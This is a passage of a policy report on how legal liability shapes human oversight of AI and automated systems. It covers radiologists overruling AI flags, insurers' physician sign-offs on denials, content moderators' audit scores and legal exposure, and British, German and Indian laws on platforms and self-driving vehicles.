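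How much less careful a radiologist seems for overruling an AI warning depends on how often the warnings are right. When participants learned that half of the flags were false alarms, they no longer judged the radiologist in the brain bleed case more harshly. Even a good tool can have that false alarm rate when the condition is rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 95% of those and 5% of the normal ones. It will flag about 48 scans with a bleed and 48 without. A juror who hears only that the AI is "95% accurate" would probably think much worse of the radiologist for overruling it.

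Learning the error rates had less effect in the cancer case. With roughly 136 people in each group, the differences of about six and seven points could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have viewed the two conditions or their outcomes differently.

A low false omission rate also helped the radiologist, which is surprising because it makes the AI look good. The researchers think any reminder that the AI is imperfect makes people more forgiving of a human's mistakes. Participants may also have reasoned that if software that rarely misses a bleed missed this one, it must have been hard to see. Either way, a hospital that measures how often its software is wrong could give its doctors useful evidence.

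### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the order of work matters. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 adults read a similar brain bleed case, in which a 50-year-old patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed worse, and ordered a CT scan to rule one out. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

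In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result and reached the same wrong conclusion both times, and 74 of 140 participants (52.9%) found a breach. That is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's group without AI, although the two experiments used different participants.

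The study did not test why the second reading helped. Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, suggests that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to accept the AI's finding without question. That explanation can't be right, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Participants may instead have given credit for extra effort, or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. They could just as reasonably have blamed the radiologist more for missing the bleed twice.

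Both of the team's experiments are as far from a real trial as the earlier ones on self-driving cars. The researchers also don't know whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the problem too. But changing the order of work made a difference of 22 points, which is large enough to interest a hospital's lawyers.

### Where court-appointed experts decide

Most countries don't use lay jurors to decide malpractice cases. In Germany, a judge usually appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore compared 248 German doctors with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults.

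All participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor chose a chemotherapy dose. The hospital's usual AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI had recommended | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
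|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

Tacconelli and colleagues stress that all three groups rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. But the doctor who rejected it also gave a non-standard dose, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. German doctors rated the non-standard dose about 0.8 points higher when the AI had recommended it, but the standard dose only 0.2 points higher, a difference that could be chance. American adults rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher for agreeing with the AI, whichever dose the doctor chose. Among German adults, the AI's recommendation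 made a small difference for the standard dose and almost none for the non-standard one.

Courts that rely on experts may therefore also favour doctors who follow AI, at least when those doctors depart from usual care. Doctors most need a defence in these cases, and a mistaken recommendation could also do a lot of damage. A doctor who doubts an AI's unusual dose would gain little legal advantage by refusing it, since German doctors rated accepting and refusing such advice about equally.

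The doctors who rated the decisions came from four academic hospitals and may have less experience of legal disputes than court-appointed experts. They rated every version well above the midpoint of the scale, so the results show differences in how reasonable a decision looked, but no version was a clear case of negligence. A missed finding on a scan might produce a different pattern, because the expert can see the right answer.

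### What a second reading costs, and what it catches

Together, these experiments give a hospital a reason to pay for extra steps even if those steps prevent no errors. In the *Nature Health* experiment, the second reading made the radiologist look much less negligent, even though the diagnosis and the injury stayed the same.

Whether a second reading is worth the money depends on how often radiologists are sued. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 studies, or about every seven years. Suppose a second reading adds one minute to each study. That comes to 1,667 hours of work per claim, which would cost about $333,000 at $200 an hour. If the second reading reduces the chance of losing by 22 percentage points, it pays for itself as legal protection only when losing costs more than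 about $1.5 million. This assumes that every claim goes to trial and involves something the AI had flagged; otherwise, the break-even figure would be higher.

A hospital can get nearly all of this legal protection with much less of the radiologist's time if the radiologist reads every scan without the AI, then looks again only when the AI disagrees. Jurors hear about the one scan that went wrong, and the radiologist would have looked at that scan twice if the AI had disagreed.

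*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* suggests how often this would happen. Two radiologists and three AI programs assessed 3,902 brain CT scans, and all five agreed that 3,517 were negative. The other 385, about 10%, needed a closer look. If only a tenth of the scans need an extra minute of work, the cost per claim in the example falls from $333,000 to $33,000, and the protection is worth the money if losing costs more than about $150,000.

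But having clinicians read each scan before they see the AI's results gives up some of the time the software might save. A hospital that bought the software to get through more scans would have less reason to hide the results until the clinician has finished reading.

The cheapest option is a second reading in name only. The mock jurors learned that the radiologist had interpreted the scan twice, but not how long the second reading took. A hospital could add a box that radiologists tick after glancing at the scan again for two seconds. Like the robot company's silent camera, the box would produce evidence without preventing accidents.

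#### Whether it prevents errors

A genuine second review should catch some mistakes, but how many depends on the reviewer. In the brain CT study, the AI programs together flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist found 16 of these, so both radiologists missed the other eight. The researchers confirmed 176 bleeds in total, though their method couldn't detect any that all five readers had missed.

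These figures are for scans read by a different person, whereas the radiologist in the *Nature Health* story checked their own work. Someone who has just decided that a scan is clear may well see what they expect. Breast screening programmes in several countries use two radiologists for this reason. In the usual procedure, which *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes, both interpret the mammogram independently, and the programme has a process for settling disagreements.

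Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result should also reduce automation bias, because the doctor will already have formed an opinion that a wrong suggestion would have to change. Bernstein accepts that this still needs testing. He told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that a second reading takes longer but lowers liability, and that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower liability. To find out which order of work produces the fewest errors, radiologists would have to read the same scans under several arrangements, which is slow and expensive.

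The timing of the AI's results also matters. At the hospital in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, trainee doctors on the night shift wrote preliminary reports on brain scans without seeing the AI's results, which a senior radiologist added the next morning. This let the trainees form their own opinions, but a warning the next morning comes too late for a stroke patient who was given the clot-dissolving drug t-PA overnight. For emergency scans, the doctor's report needs to be compared with the AI's results within minutes.

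#### A quality programme built from lawsuits

vRad's own arrangement shows how malpractice claims can shape oversight directly. Strong and colleagues studied the company's claims and identified the five conditions that cost the most when radiologists missed them, including brain bleeds and blood clots in the lungs. They then built a quality programme around these conditions.

The radiologist does not see the AI's result until after signing the report. Software then compares the report with the AI's result. If they conflict, a second radiologist reviews the case and sends it back to the first for another look. The first radiologist always decides whether to change the report.

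The company almost certainly chose the conditions because of liability, since it ranked them by what claims cost. A safety team might have chosen them anyway because they are dangerous. Strong's stated reason for running the AI last is to avoid biasing radiologists, not to look better in court, and no law required the arrangement. This is better evidence of liability improving an oversight job than anything the self-driving car companies told Senator Markey. But it involves civil liability, and insurers or employers usually pay much of that, so it is weak evidence about the effect of threatening doctors personally.

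### What the file shows when doctor and AI disagree

A second reading can protect a radiologist in court only if there is proof that it happened. The software would have to save the first opinion with a timestamp and lock it before showing the AI's result. Without that record, the jury would have only the radiologist's word that they read the scan independently.

The same record can hurt the radiologist. In a process like vRad's, the hospital could have the signed report, the AI's output, the second radiologist's opinion and the first radiologist's final decision. If the first radiologist refuses to amend the report and is wrong, the file will show that they dismissed two warnings. If they amend it quickly, the patient may get the right treatment in time, and there may be no injury to sue over.

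Little public information exists on which of these records hospitals keep, or for how long. Besides the AI's answer and the doctor's, a fair file would include the software version, the score it gave, its threshold for raising a flag, and its recent false alarm rate on that hospital's patients. In the brain bleed experiment, information about false alarms lowered the share of participants who sided with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. If a hospital stored every flag but never counted the false ones, its records could be used against its doctors but would lack this evidence in their defense.

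Developers hold much of this information. Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals use their licences to require developers to disclose it, including how the model was validated and how to audit its performance. They think hospitals can get these terms because many developers are competing for their business and data.

Hospitals may be tempted not to keep records of disagreements between doctors and AI software, since those records could embarrass someone. This would be bad for patients, because disagreements are the best available sample of cases where either the doctor or the software was wrong. A hospital could use them to find a doctor who needs training or a model that has stopped working well. The records could also hurt the hospital in court if it knew the software was failing and left it in use.

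### Who pays under the contract

A software licence can shift the cost of an error between the developer and the hospital, though it usually can't stop the patient from suing. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for those caused by poor deployment or misuse. The licence can also require the developer to carry a minimum amount of insurance.

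Human oversight blurs this division. Suppose the AI labels a scan normal, the radiologist agrees, and the patient wins $1 million. The hospital argues that the model's output was wrong. The developer replies that it instructed doctors to check every scan, so relying on the output was misuse. The developer can almost always make this argument, because nearly every AI error that reaches a patient will have passed a clinician who failed to stop it.

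Some lawyers advise developers to prepare that argument in advance. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* recommends that marketing and training materials describe AI as an "adjunct" to independent medical judgement, and notes that contracts can be a useful defence. This advice is sensible if doctors actually check the tool's output, but harder to defend if the developer also markets the tool as a way to save doctors time.

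Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents (Tanner 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said that the health care provider is liable in most American states. But Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought its own malpractice insurance. Such insurance becomes more important as software acts with less supervision, because there may be no negligent doctor whose insurer will pay.

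In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for legislation to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended when it harms a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform. It also argues that a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular AI product should be responsible for the harmful errors that result, as Bettelheim reports. The AMA reasons that doctors should not have to keep AI from harming patients when so much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

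The AMA's position is unsurprising because it represents doctors, but its point about compulsory tools is strong. A hospital's employee often can't refuse a bad tool the way a surgeon who picks their own can. But if "using the tool as intended" included accepting its output without checking it, a broad liability shield would protect the doctors who check least. Requiring proof of an independent reading would preserve a reason to check.

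The public may not share the AMA's view of who is responsible. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who reported that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argue that people overestimate how much control the human has, an explanation close to Elish's. A contract between two companies can determine which of them pays, but it will not change how jurors view the doctor.

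### A doctor's signature on an insurer's denial

American health insurers also employ doctors as overseers. Software compares a claim with the insurer's rules, and a doctor approves the decision not to pay. These doctors never meet the patient, and approving denials quickly saves their employer money.

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. At that speed, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with the 15,000 hours needed to spend three minutes on each.

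Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. It also said the system used simple sorting, not AI. But the doctors' role would have been the same with a more sophisticated program, and nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

Several laws require a person to review or decide health insurance denials based on medical necessity. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older people, require a physician or another suitable professional to review them. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make decisions about medical necessity and has barred insurers from letting AI deny care on those grounds. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director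 to review each of these denials individually and use independent judgement.

None of these laws sets a minimum time for review. An insurer that wants to comply cheaply can have a doctor open each file separately but decide within seconds. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is stricter as written, but a regulator would need the insurer's logs to enforce it.

Doctors who sign denials also face much less legal risk from patients than doctors who treat them. Most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer, and federal law generally limits what they can recover for a denial to the value of the benefit. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that patients in these plans could not use a Texas law to claim damages for injuries they blamed on a denial. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a $2,000 scan may therefore owe little more than $2,000,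 even if the delay seriously harms the patient. Since many patients never appeal, the insurer can save money by denying too many claims.

Radiologists face a serious risk of being sued and have some reason to order too many tests, whereas an insurer's reviewer faces little risk and has some reason to approve denials too quickly. The comparison is loose because their jobs and employers differ so much, but it suggests that requiring a human signature achieves very little if nobody faces consequences for wrongly signing off.

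In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy on AI in coverage decisions. According to JUCM, the policy opposes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems as substitutes for physician review. AMA materials describe AI as an assistive tool that should remain under physicians' oversight. Regulators could test whether physicians actually oversee the software by comparing how long they spend on each file with how often appeals overturn their decisions. Regulators could also plant a few claims that the software has wrongly marked for denial and count how many the physicians catch.

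## Content moderators

A doctor who wrongly signs an insurer's denial faces little legal risk, and a content moderator who makes a wrong decision seems to face even less. There is no well-known case of anyone prosecuting or suing an ordinary moderator for wrongly removing a post or leaving one up. A quick web search found lawsuits by moderators against companies, but no court cases against moderators over their decisions. The search was not thorough, and a small local case might never reach the news. But in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. If people often sued moderators over such mistakes, some of the lawsuits would probably be easy to find.

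The law mostly targets platforms or a few named officers. Moderators answer to their employer, which scores their decisions and can fire them. Their job therefore gives some idea of how companies design oversight when the overseer faces almost no legal risk.

### Why moderators stay out of court

People who lose an account usually can't find out who reviewed it, and they would gain little by suing someone on a low wage. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services from most civil suits over what users post and what the services remove. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Factsheet Content Moderation* (2024) describes a user who sued Twitter for suspending his account over a tweet criticising Islam. The court dismissed the case because Twitter was immune. In 2014 an appeals court applied the same protection to Mark Zuckerberg personally,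 in a suit over how slowly Facebook had removed a page, so Section 230 would probably protect a moderator too.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, but prosecutors would struggle to convict a moderator for other reasons. If a moderator overlooks a death threat and someone carries it out, the attacker's own decision comes between the mistake and the death. Crimes involving online content also tend to require knowledge or intent, not just negligence.

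Section 77 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists "moderating" among the activities that can lead to ten years in prison, but only if the person intends to facilitate child sexual abuse. An employee who mistakenly clears an abusive image would not commit this offence. The section is aimed at people who run abuse sites. Prosecutors usually charge these people with offences involving indecent images, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The new offence had not come into force by August 2026.

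Moderators can still take the blame in public. In August 2020 Facebook left up a militia's page calling for armed people to gather in Kenosha, Wisconsin, although users had reported it hundreds of times. A gunman killed two people in the city that night. Mark Zuckerberg called the failure an operational mistake and said the contractors who received the first complaints had missed it. But Facebook's own system had sent the complaints to those contractors instead of its specialist team for dangerous organisations. Facebook also said it had no evidence that the gunman followed the page, so removing it might not have prevented the deaths.

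### Laws aimed at named staff

The best-known prosecution over a failure to moderate involved executives. In 2006, pupils in Turin uploaded a video to Google Video of themselves bullying an autistic schoolmate. Google said it removed the video within hours of hearing from the police, but by then it had been online for about two months. According to Pinsent Masons, prosecutors charged four Google employees with privacy and defamation offences, and a court gave three of them suspended six-month sentences for breaching privacy law. None of the three worked in Italy, and Google said they had nothing to do with the upload.

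An appeals court overturned the convictions in 2012, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals a year later. Orrick's *Italy’s High Court Upholds Acquittal of Google Executives In Video Privacy Case* (2013) reports that the appeals court rejected the argument that Google should have screened users' videos before they appeared. The final acquittal came more than seven years after the upload, so the case may have worried executives elsewhere even though the prosecution failed.

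India's IT Rules of 2021 establish in advance who will be answerable. Platforms with more than five million users in the country must appoint three officers who live there, one for legal compliance, one for users' complaints, and one to deal with the police. A platform originally had 36 hours to obey a removal request or challenge it in court, according to *Big Tech in India has a new recruiting challenge* (Mukherji, 2021). Lawyers told Mukherji that if the platform missed the deadline, the compliance officer could face charges such as obstructing an investigation or abetting a crime.

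A compliance officer could easily become a moral crumple zone. The officer can't control how many requests arrive, and Mukherji reports that companies might have to review hundreds of thousands a week under a vague definition of what is objectionable. But the officer is a senior employee who knows the risk in advance and, like a corporate security chief, can bargain over it. Companies told to fill these posts did have trouble finding candidates. Twitter's first grievance officer left after about three weeks, for reasons that are not public. The government then argued in court that Twitter had lost its immunity for users' posts by missing the deadline for appointments.

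Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* has a narrower offence. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information from a platform and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the platform fails to comply, that manager commits a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Fountain Court (2023) called this individual liability "highly unusual" while Parliament was still debating it. The offence covers failures to answer the regulator, not a moderator's mistake about a post. Other provisions can make senior officers liable when a company defies certain formal orders from Ofcom on child safety.

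Britain's newer Crime and Policing Act will let police order a platform to remove an individual illegal post about knives or other weapons within 48 hours. These powers were also not yet in force in summer 2026. According to UK Parliament, the penalties are up to £60,000 for the company and up to £10,000 for a designated executive based in the UK. Either can first ask for a review of the order. The moderator who left the post up faces no penalty under this rule.

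### Where staff live and how fast posts come down

An executive can avoid some of these risks by moving abroad. In June 2021, police in the Indian city of Ghaziabad opened a case over inflammatory tweets, alleging that Twitter had not tried to delete them. SFLC.in reports that the police sought to question Manish Maheshwari, who ran Twitter's Indian business from Bengaluru. Within weeks he faced a second case, over a map on Twitter's website that misrepresented India, according to Global Voices' *Social media companies could be liable for user generated content in India* (2021). A court quashed the Ghaziabad summons in July, and in August Twitter moved Maheshwari to a job in San Francisco. The police cases were an obvious reason for the move, though Twitter did not publicly link the two.

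India's residence requirement stops companies from moving the three officers abroad. The British weapons rule is looser, because a platform with no suitable manager living in the UK can confirm this to the police. A £10,000 penalty probably won't make a manager emigrate, but a prison sentence might if a future law had the same exception.

Threats against local employees can also get content removed. In September 2021 Apple and Google took down a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in Russia. Senior management made this decision under extreme pressure, so it is weak evidence about routine moderation. But it shows that a government can influence a platform by threatening a few employees who had no part in creating the content.

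Even without such threats, a compliance officer has a reason to remove too much. Leaving an unlawful post online could lead to a criminal charge, while removing a lawful one usually leads only to a complaint. Defensive medicine follows similar reasoning. United Nations human rights experts warned India that the severity of its penalties "incentivises the restriction of content", according to Law.asia's *IT rules put Twitter in the crosshairs*, but this was a prediction and they had not measured the effect.

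India has since shortened the deadlines. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours instead of 36 to act on government or court orders, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* reports that the limit for complaints about nudity or sexual deepfakes fell from 24 hours to two.

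These limits change staffing. Dalmia's *Checklist for compliance with the Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines* advises platforms to set up rapid response teams that work around the clock. Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays or illness. A team with three hours also has little time to ask a lawyer whether an order is valid. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, Britain's new limit for reported intimate images is 48 hours. That makes it easier to leave difficult cases until the right person is at work.

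The platforms themselves must meet all these deadlines and can lose legal protection or pay penalties if they don't. They would need round-the-clock teams in India even if no employee could go to prison, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra speed comes from the officers' fear of prosecution.

### Handling illegal images

Moderators risk criminal liability when they handle images of child sexual abuse, because the law can treat copying or possessing such an image as a crime whatever happens to it next. English courts have held that downloading or opening a file can count as "making" an image. The *Online Safety Act 2023* added a specific defence for Ofcom, but platforms' moderators have no equivalent. They have to rely on the general defence that making the image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, a separate defence of having a legitimate reason to possess it, and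 guidance from police and prosecutors that protects people who come across images at work and handle them properly.

American law gives clearer protection. Platforms must report apparent abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and federal law shields their employees and agents from most civil claims and criminal charges arising from reporting and preserving the material. "Agents" should include many outsourced moderators. The protection does not cover intentional misconduct, so a moderator who keeps a copy for some other purpose can still go to prison. Platforms must also minimise the number of employees who can see the images.

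A company can have software compare each upload with digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA recognise copies even after small changes, so nobody has to open them. A person still has to look at new images. A careful company sends these to a small trained team, blocks copying and screenshots, and logs who opened each file. The team reports the image and keeps it as evidence in restricted storage until the company can legally delete it.

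Contractors may not always meet this standard. In 2022 *Forbes* reported that former moderators at Teleperformance, a TikTok contractor, said a widely shared training document contained real abuse images. TikTok denied that its training materials contained such images. If the moderators were right, Teleperformance had exposed its trainees to illegal material that few of them needed to see.

Other tools came from moderators' lawsuits over psychological harm. In Mind Matters (2022), a former TikTok moderator named Frazier describes severe panic attacks and says the company allowed only one 15-minute break in the first four hours of a shift. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle similar claims by American moderators, and to mute audio by default and show videos in black and white. This is direct evidence that civil liability changed moderators' tools, but the company was liable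 for harming moderators, not for their mistakes.

#### Testing AI models for abuse images

British law has also discouraged people from checking whether AI models can produce abuse images, because a successful test could create one. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained that existing law blocked companies from running these tests or put them at significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not properly check whether their safeguards worked. Hanson told the House of Lords the same month that testers could face prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

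The Crime and Policing Act addresses this by letting the government create a legal defence for authorised testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* lists AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online, as examples of who could qualify. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation and make breaking them an offence punishable by a fine.

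This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but the Act protects testers only once the government has made regulations and authorised each tester. A researcher who starts before then, even with good intentions, could commit an offence. Here the threat of prosecution discourages the safety check itself, and a narrow exemption with conditions seems better than asking testers to trust prosecutors.

### How a quality score works

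Most decisions moderators make do not involve illegal images, and their main worry is a quality score. In 2019 Casey Newton of *The Verge* reported that a moderator at a Phoenix office where the outsourcing company Cognizant reviewed posts for Facebook might judge up to 400 posts a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. Frazier's lawsuit later alleged that TikTok moderators had at most 25 seconds per video, with several videos on the screen at once.

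Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions. A Cognizant auditor compared them with Facebook's policy, and Facebook's own staff then checked some of the auditor's decisions. The moderator had to choose the right reason as well as the right action, so removing a post under the wrong rule counted as an error. The accuracy target was 95%. Moderators told Newton that Cognizant could fire people for a handful of errors a week. One auditor said that angry moderators had waited by his car to make him change a ruling.

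Such a small sample makes the weekly score unreliable. Suppose a moderator makes the right decision 95% of the time, and an auditor accurately checks 50 of those decisions each week. Three errors are enough to miss the target, and this will happen by chance in about 46% of weeks. Even a moderator who is right 97% of the time will miss it in about one week in five. An employer could reduce this problem by averaging scores over several months before disciplining anyone.

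Outsourcing adds to the pressure. Newton reported that Cognizant's contract for its Tampa office required 98% accuracy, which the office had never consistently achieved. Facebook wrote the policies and could change them at short notice, but Cognizant still had to meet the target. Cognizant could pass that pressure on to moderators much more easily than ask Facebook for simpler rules. Outsourcing doesn't always protect a platform from its moderators' employment claims, though. In 2024 a Kenyan appeals court let moderators employed through a contractor continue their case against Facebook's parent company, Meta.

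Content moderators are monitored closely and supported poorly, which is what critics expect when overseers might go to prison, yet moderators face almost no risk of prison. Pressure to keep costs low, public criticism of bad decisions and contracts between companies are enough to produce these conditions. Removing personal liability from safety drivers or doctors would therefore not guarantee them well-designed jobs.

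### When agreement counts as accuracy

A quality score rewards good judgement only if the auditor can recognise it. One moderator complained to Newton that the score measured only agreement with the auditor. If they both left up an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct.

Showing everyone the software's suggested answer could make this much worse. Suppose software labels 1,000 posts and gets 950 right. One moderator accepts every label, while another corrects all 50 mistakes. Their audit results depend on whether the auditors judge the posts independently or can see the labels too. The last column assumes that auditors who see the labels follow the software on 40 of its 50 mistakes.

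| Moderator | True accuracy | Score from independent, accurate auditors | Score from auditors who see the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Corrects every mistake | 100% | 100% | 96% |

When auditors see the labels, the perfect moderator scores lower than the one who never checks anything, and would miss a 98% target. Independent auditors rank the two correctly, but the moderator who never checks still meets a 95% target. An employer would learn more by planting mislabelled posts and counting how many each moderator catches.

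Moderators who each apply their own idea of a fair policy would treat identical posts differently, so a platform can reasonably expect them to follow its rules even when they disagree. But moderators also need a way to report that a rule gives an absurd result without being marked down for it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that companies treat the errors such workers flag as training signals, not professional judgements. Their article is commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the problem it identifies is real if moderators can only respond to the software with "agree" or "disagree".

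### Replacing moderators with AI

Platforms are now cutting many of these jobs. In 2025 TikTok planned to replace a Berlin moderation team of about 150 people with AI and outside contractors, which led to strikes. That August it put hundreds of British jobs at risk, mostly in London, and said automation already removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. In March 2026 Meta said it would rely less on outside vendors as it introduced more advanced AI to enforce its rules.

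Cost is a likely reason, and AI can also remove posts faster. TikTok announced the British cuts weeks after new child safety duties took effect under the Online Safety Act. Making a platform more responsible for content therefore doesn't necessarily lead it to employ more moderators. It could employ fewer if it thinks software will meet the rules more reliably.

The moderators who remain may look worse under the old scoring system. Suppose a moderator is right on 99% of easy posts and 80% of hard ones. If four-fifths of the posts are easy, the moderator's overall accuracy is about 95%. Once AI takes over the easy posts, that accuracy falls to 80%, even though the moderator is just as skilled as before. An employer that keeps the 95% target would be punishing moderators for being given harder posts.

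## Laws that move liability from the overseer to the firm

India and Britain have made named managers answerable for some of a platform's failures. Lawmakers have gone further with self-driving cars, and some now protect the person in the seat or direct the police to the company. But they wrote these rules mainly for cars that no longer need a safety driver, which does little for safety drivers like Vasquez. Laws on other kinds of AI often require a human overseer without settling who is to blame when that person fails.

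### Britain's immunity for the person in the seat

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone in an authorised self-driving car who could take the controls but is letting the car drive itself. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, prosecutors can't charge the user-in-charge with dangerous driving.

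The protection also covers some crashes just after a handoff. Suppose the car pulls out in front of a van and the person grabs the wheel a second before impact. They remain immune if the crash resulted from what the car had done, unless their own driving after taking over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Avery's participants put most of the fault on the driver even when a crash came moments after a handoff in heavy rain, but a British court would have to ask whether the driver did anything wrong in those moments.

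If the car issues a "transition demand", telling the person to take over, the immunity usually ends once the time allowed for responding runs out. The immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so the police can still charge someone who is drunk or unlicensed. A person also loses the immunity by tampering with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't allowed to.

To claim immunity, defendants have to prove that the car was driving itself and that the time for taking over had not run out. Most of the evidence will be in the car's records, which the company is likely to hold. According to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, the government is considering giving insurers wider access to vehicle data. Defendants will need access at least as much, because without it a person entitled to immunity could have no way to prove it.

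The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that this company is called the "authorised self-driving entity", and that a car that can travel with nobody in charge must also have a licensed operator. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists fines and suspensions among the penalties, and notes that giving false safety information can lead to criminal liability if someone dies or is seriously injured.

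The company doesn't inherit the driver's criminal liability, however. If a car kills somebody because of an honest mistake in its software, there may be no driving offence. Prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross failure in which senior managers played a substantial part. Victims don't have to wait for a prosecution, because under a 2018 Act the car's insurer compensates them, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*.

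The sections of the Act that grant this immunity are not yet in force. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Other parts start earlier. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. From 7 January 2027, companies will face limits on marketing driver assistance as if it were self-driving, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports. Those limits may help ordinary drivers like McGee, who could otherwise misunderstand how closely they have to watch the road.

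Safety drivers in trials will probably get no immunity even after 2027. The immunity applies only to authorised cars, and companies usually run trials because their cars aren't ready for authorisation. To qualify, a car must be able to travel autonomously. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains this as driving itself while nobody monitors it in order to intervene immediately. Safety drivers are employed to do that monitoring, so a car that still needs one doesn't meet this test.

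A British safety driver is therefore still legally an ordinary driver and can go to prison for up to five years for causing death by careless driving. Carelessness is easier to prove than the gross failure that Arizona requires for criminal negligence, so someone in Vasquez's position might be easier to convict in Britain.

It makes sense to treat trials differently, since a trial car may depend on the safety driver to prevent a death. But Parliament could still have made the company legally responsible for the shifts, staffing and extra tasks that make watching harder. For trials, the government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* instead builds on a code of practice.

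### Germany's technical supervisor and California's notices

Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres from a distance. The supervisor must assess a manoeuvre when the car can't continue alone, switch the system off when the car signals the need, respond to warnings about the car's technical condition, and contact the passengers after the car has stopped itself for safety. The car must signal early enough for the supervisor to respond.

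This job is much easier to do well than Vasquez's, because the supervisor doesn't have to watch the road continuously. But it also gives prosecutors a named person with a written list of duties. If a supervisor wrongly told a car to pass a school bus, as the remote agent in Austin did, and the car hit a child, prosecutors could consider a charge of causing injury by negligence. They couldn't charge the company, because German law allows administrative fines against companies but not criminal convictions. They could charge a manager, though it is usually hard to prove what that manager did wrong.

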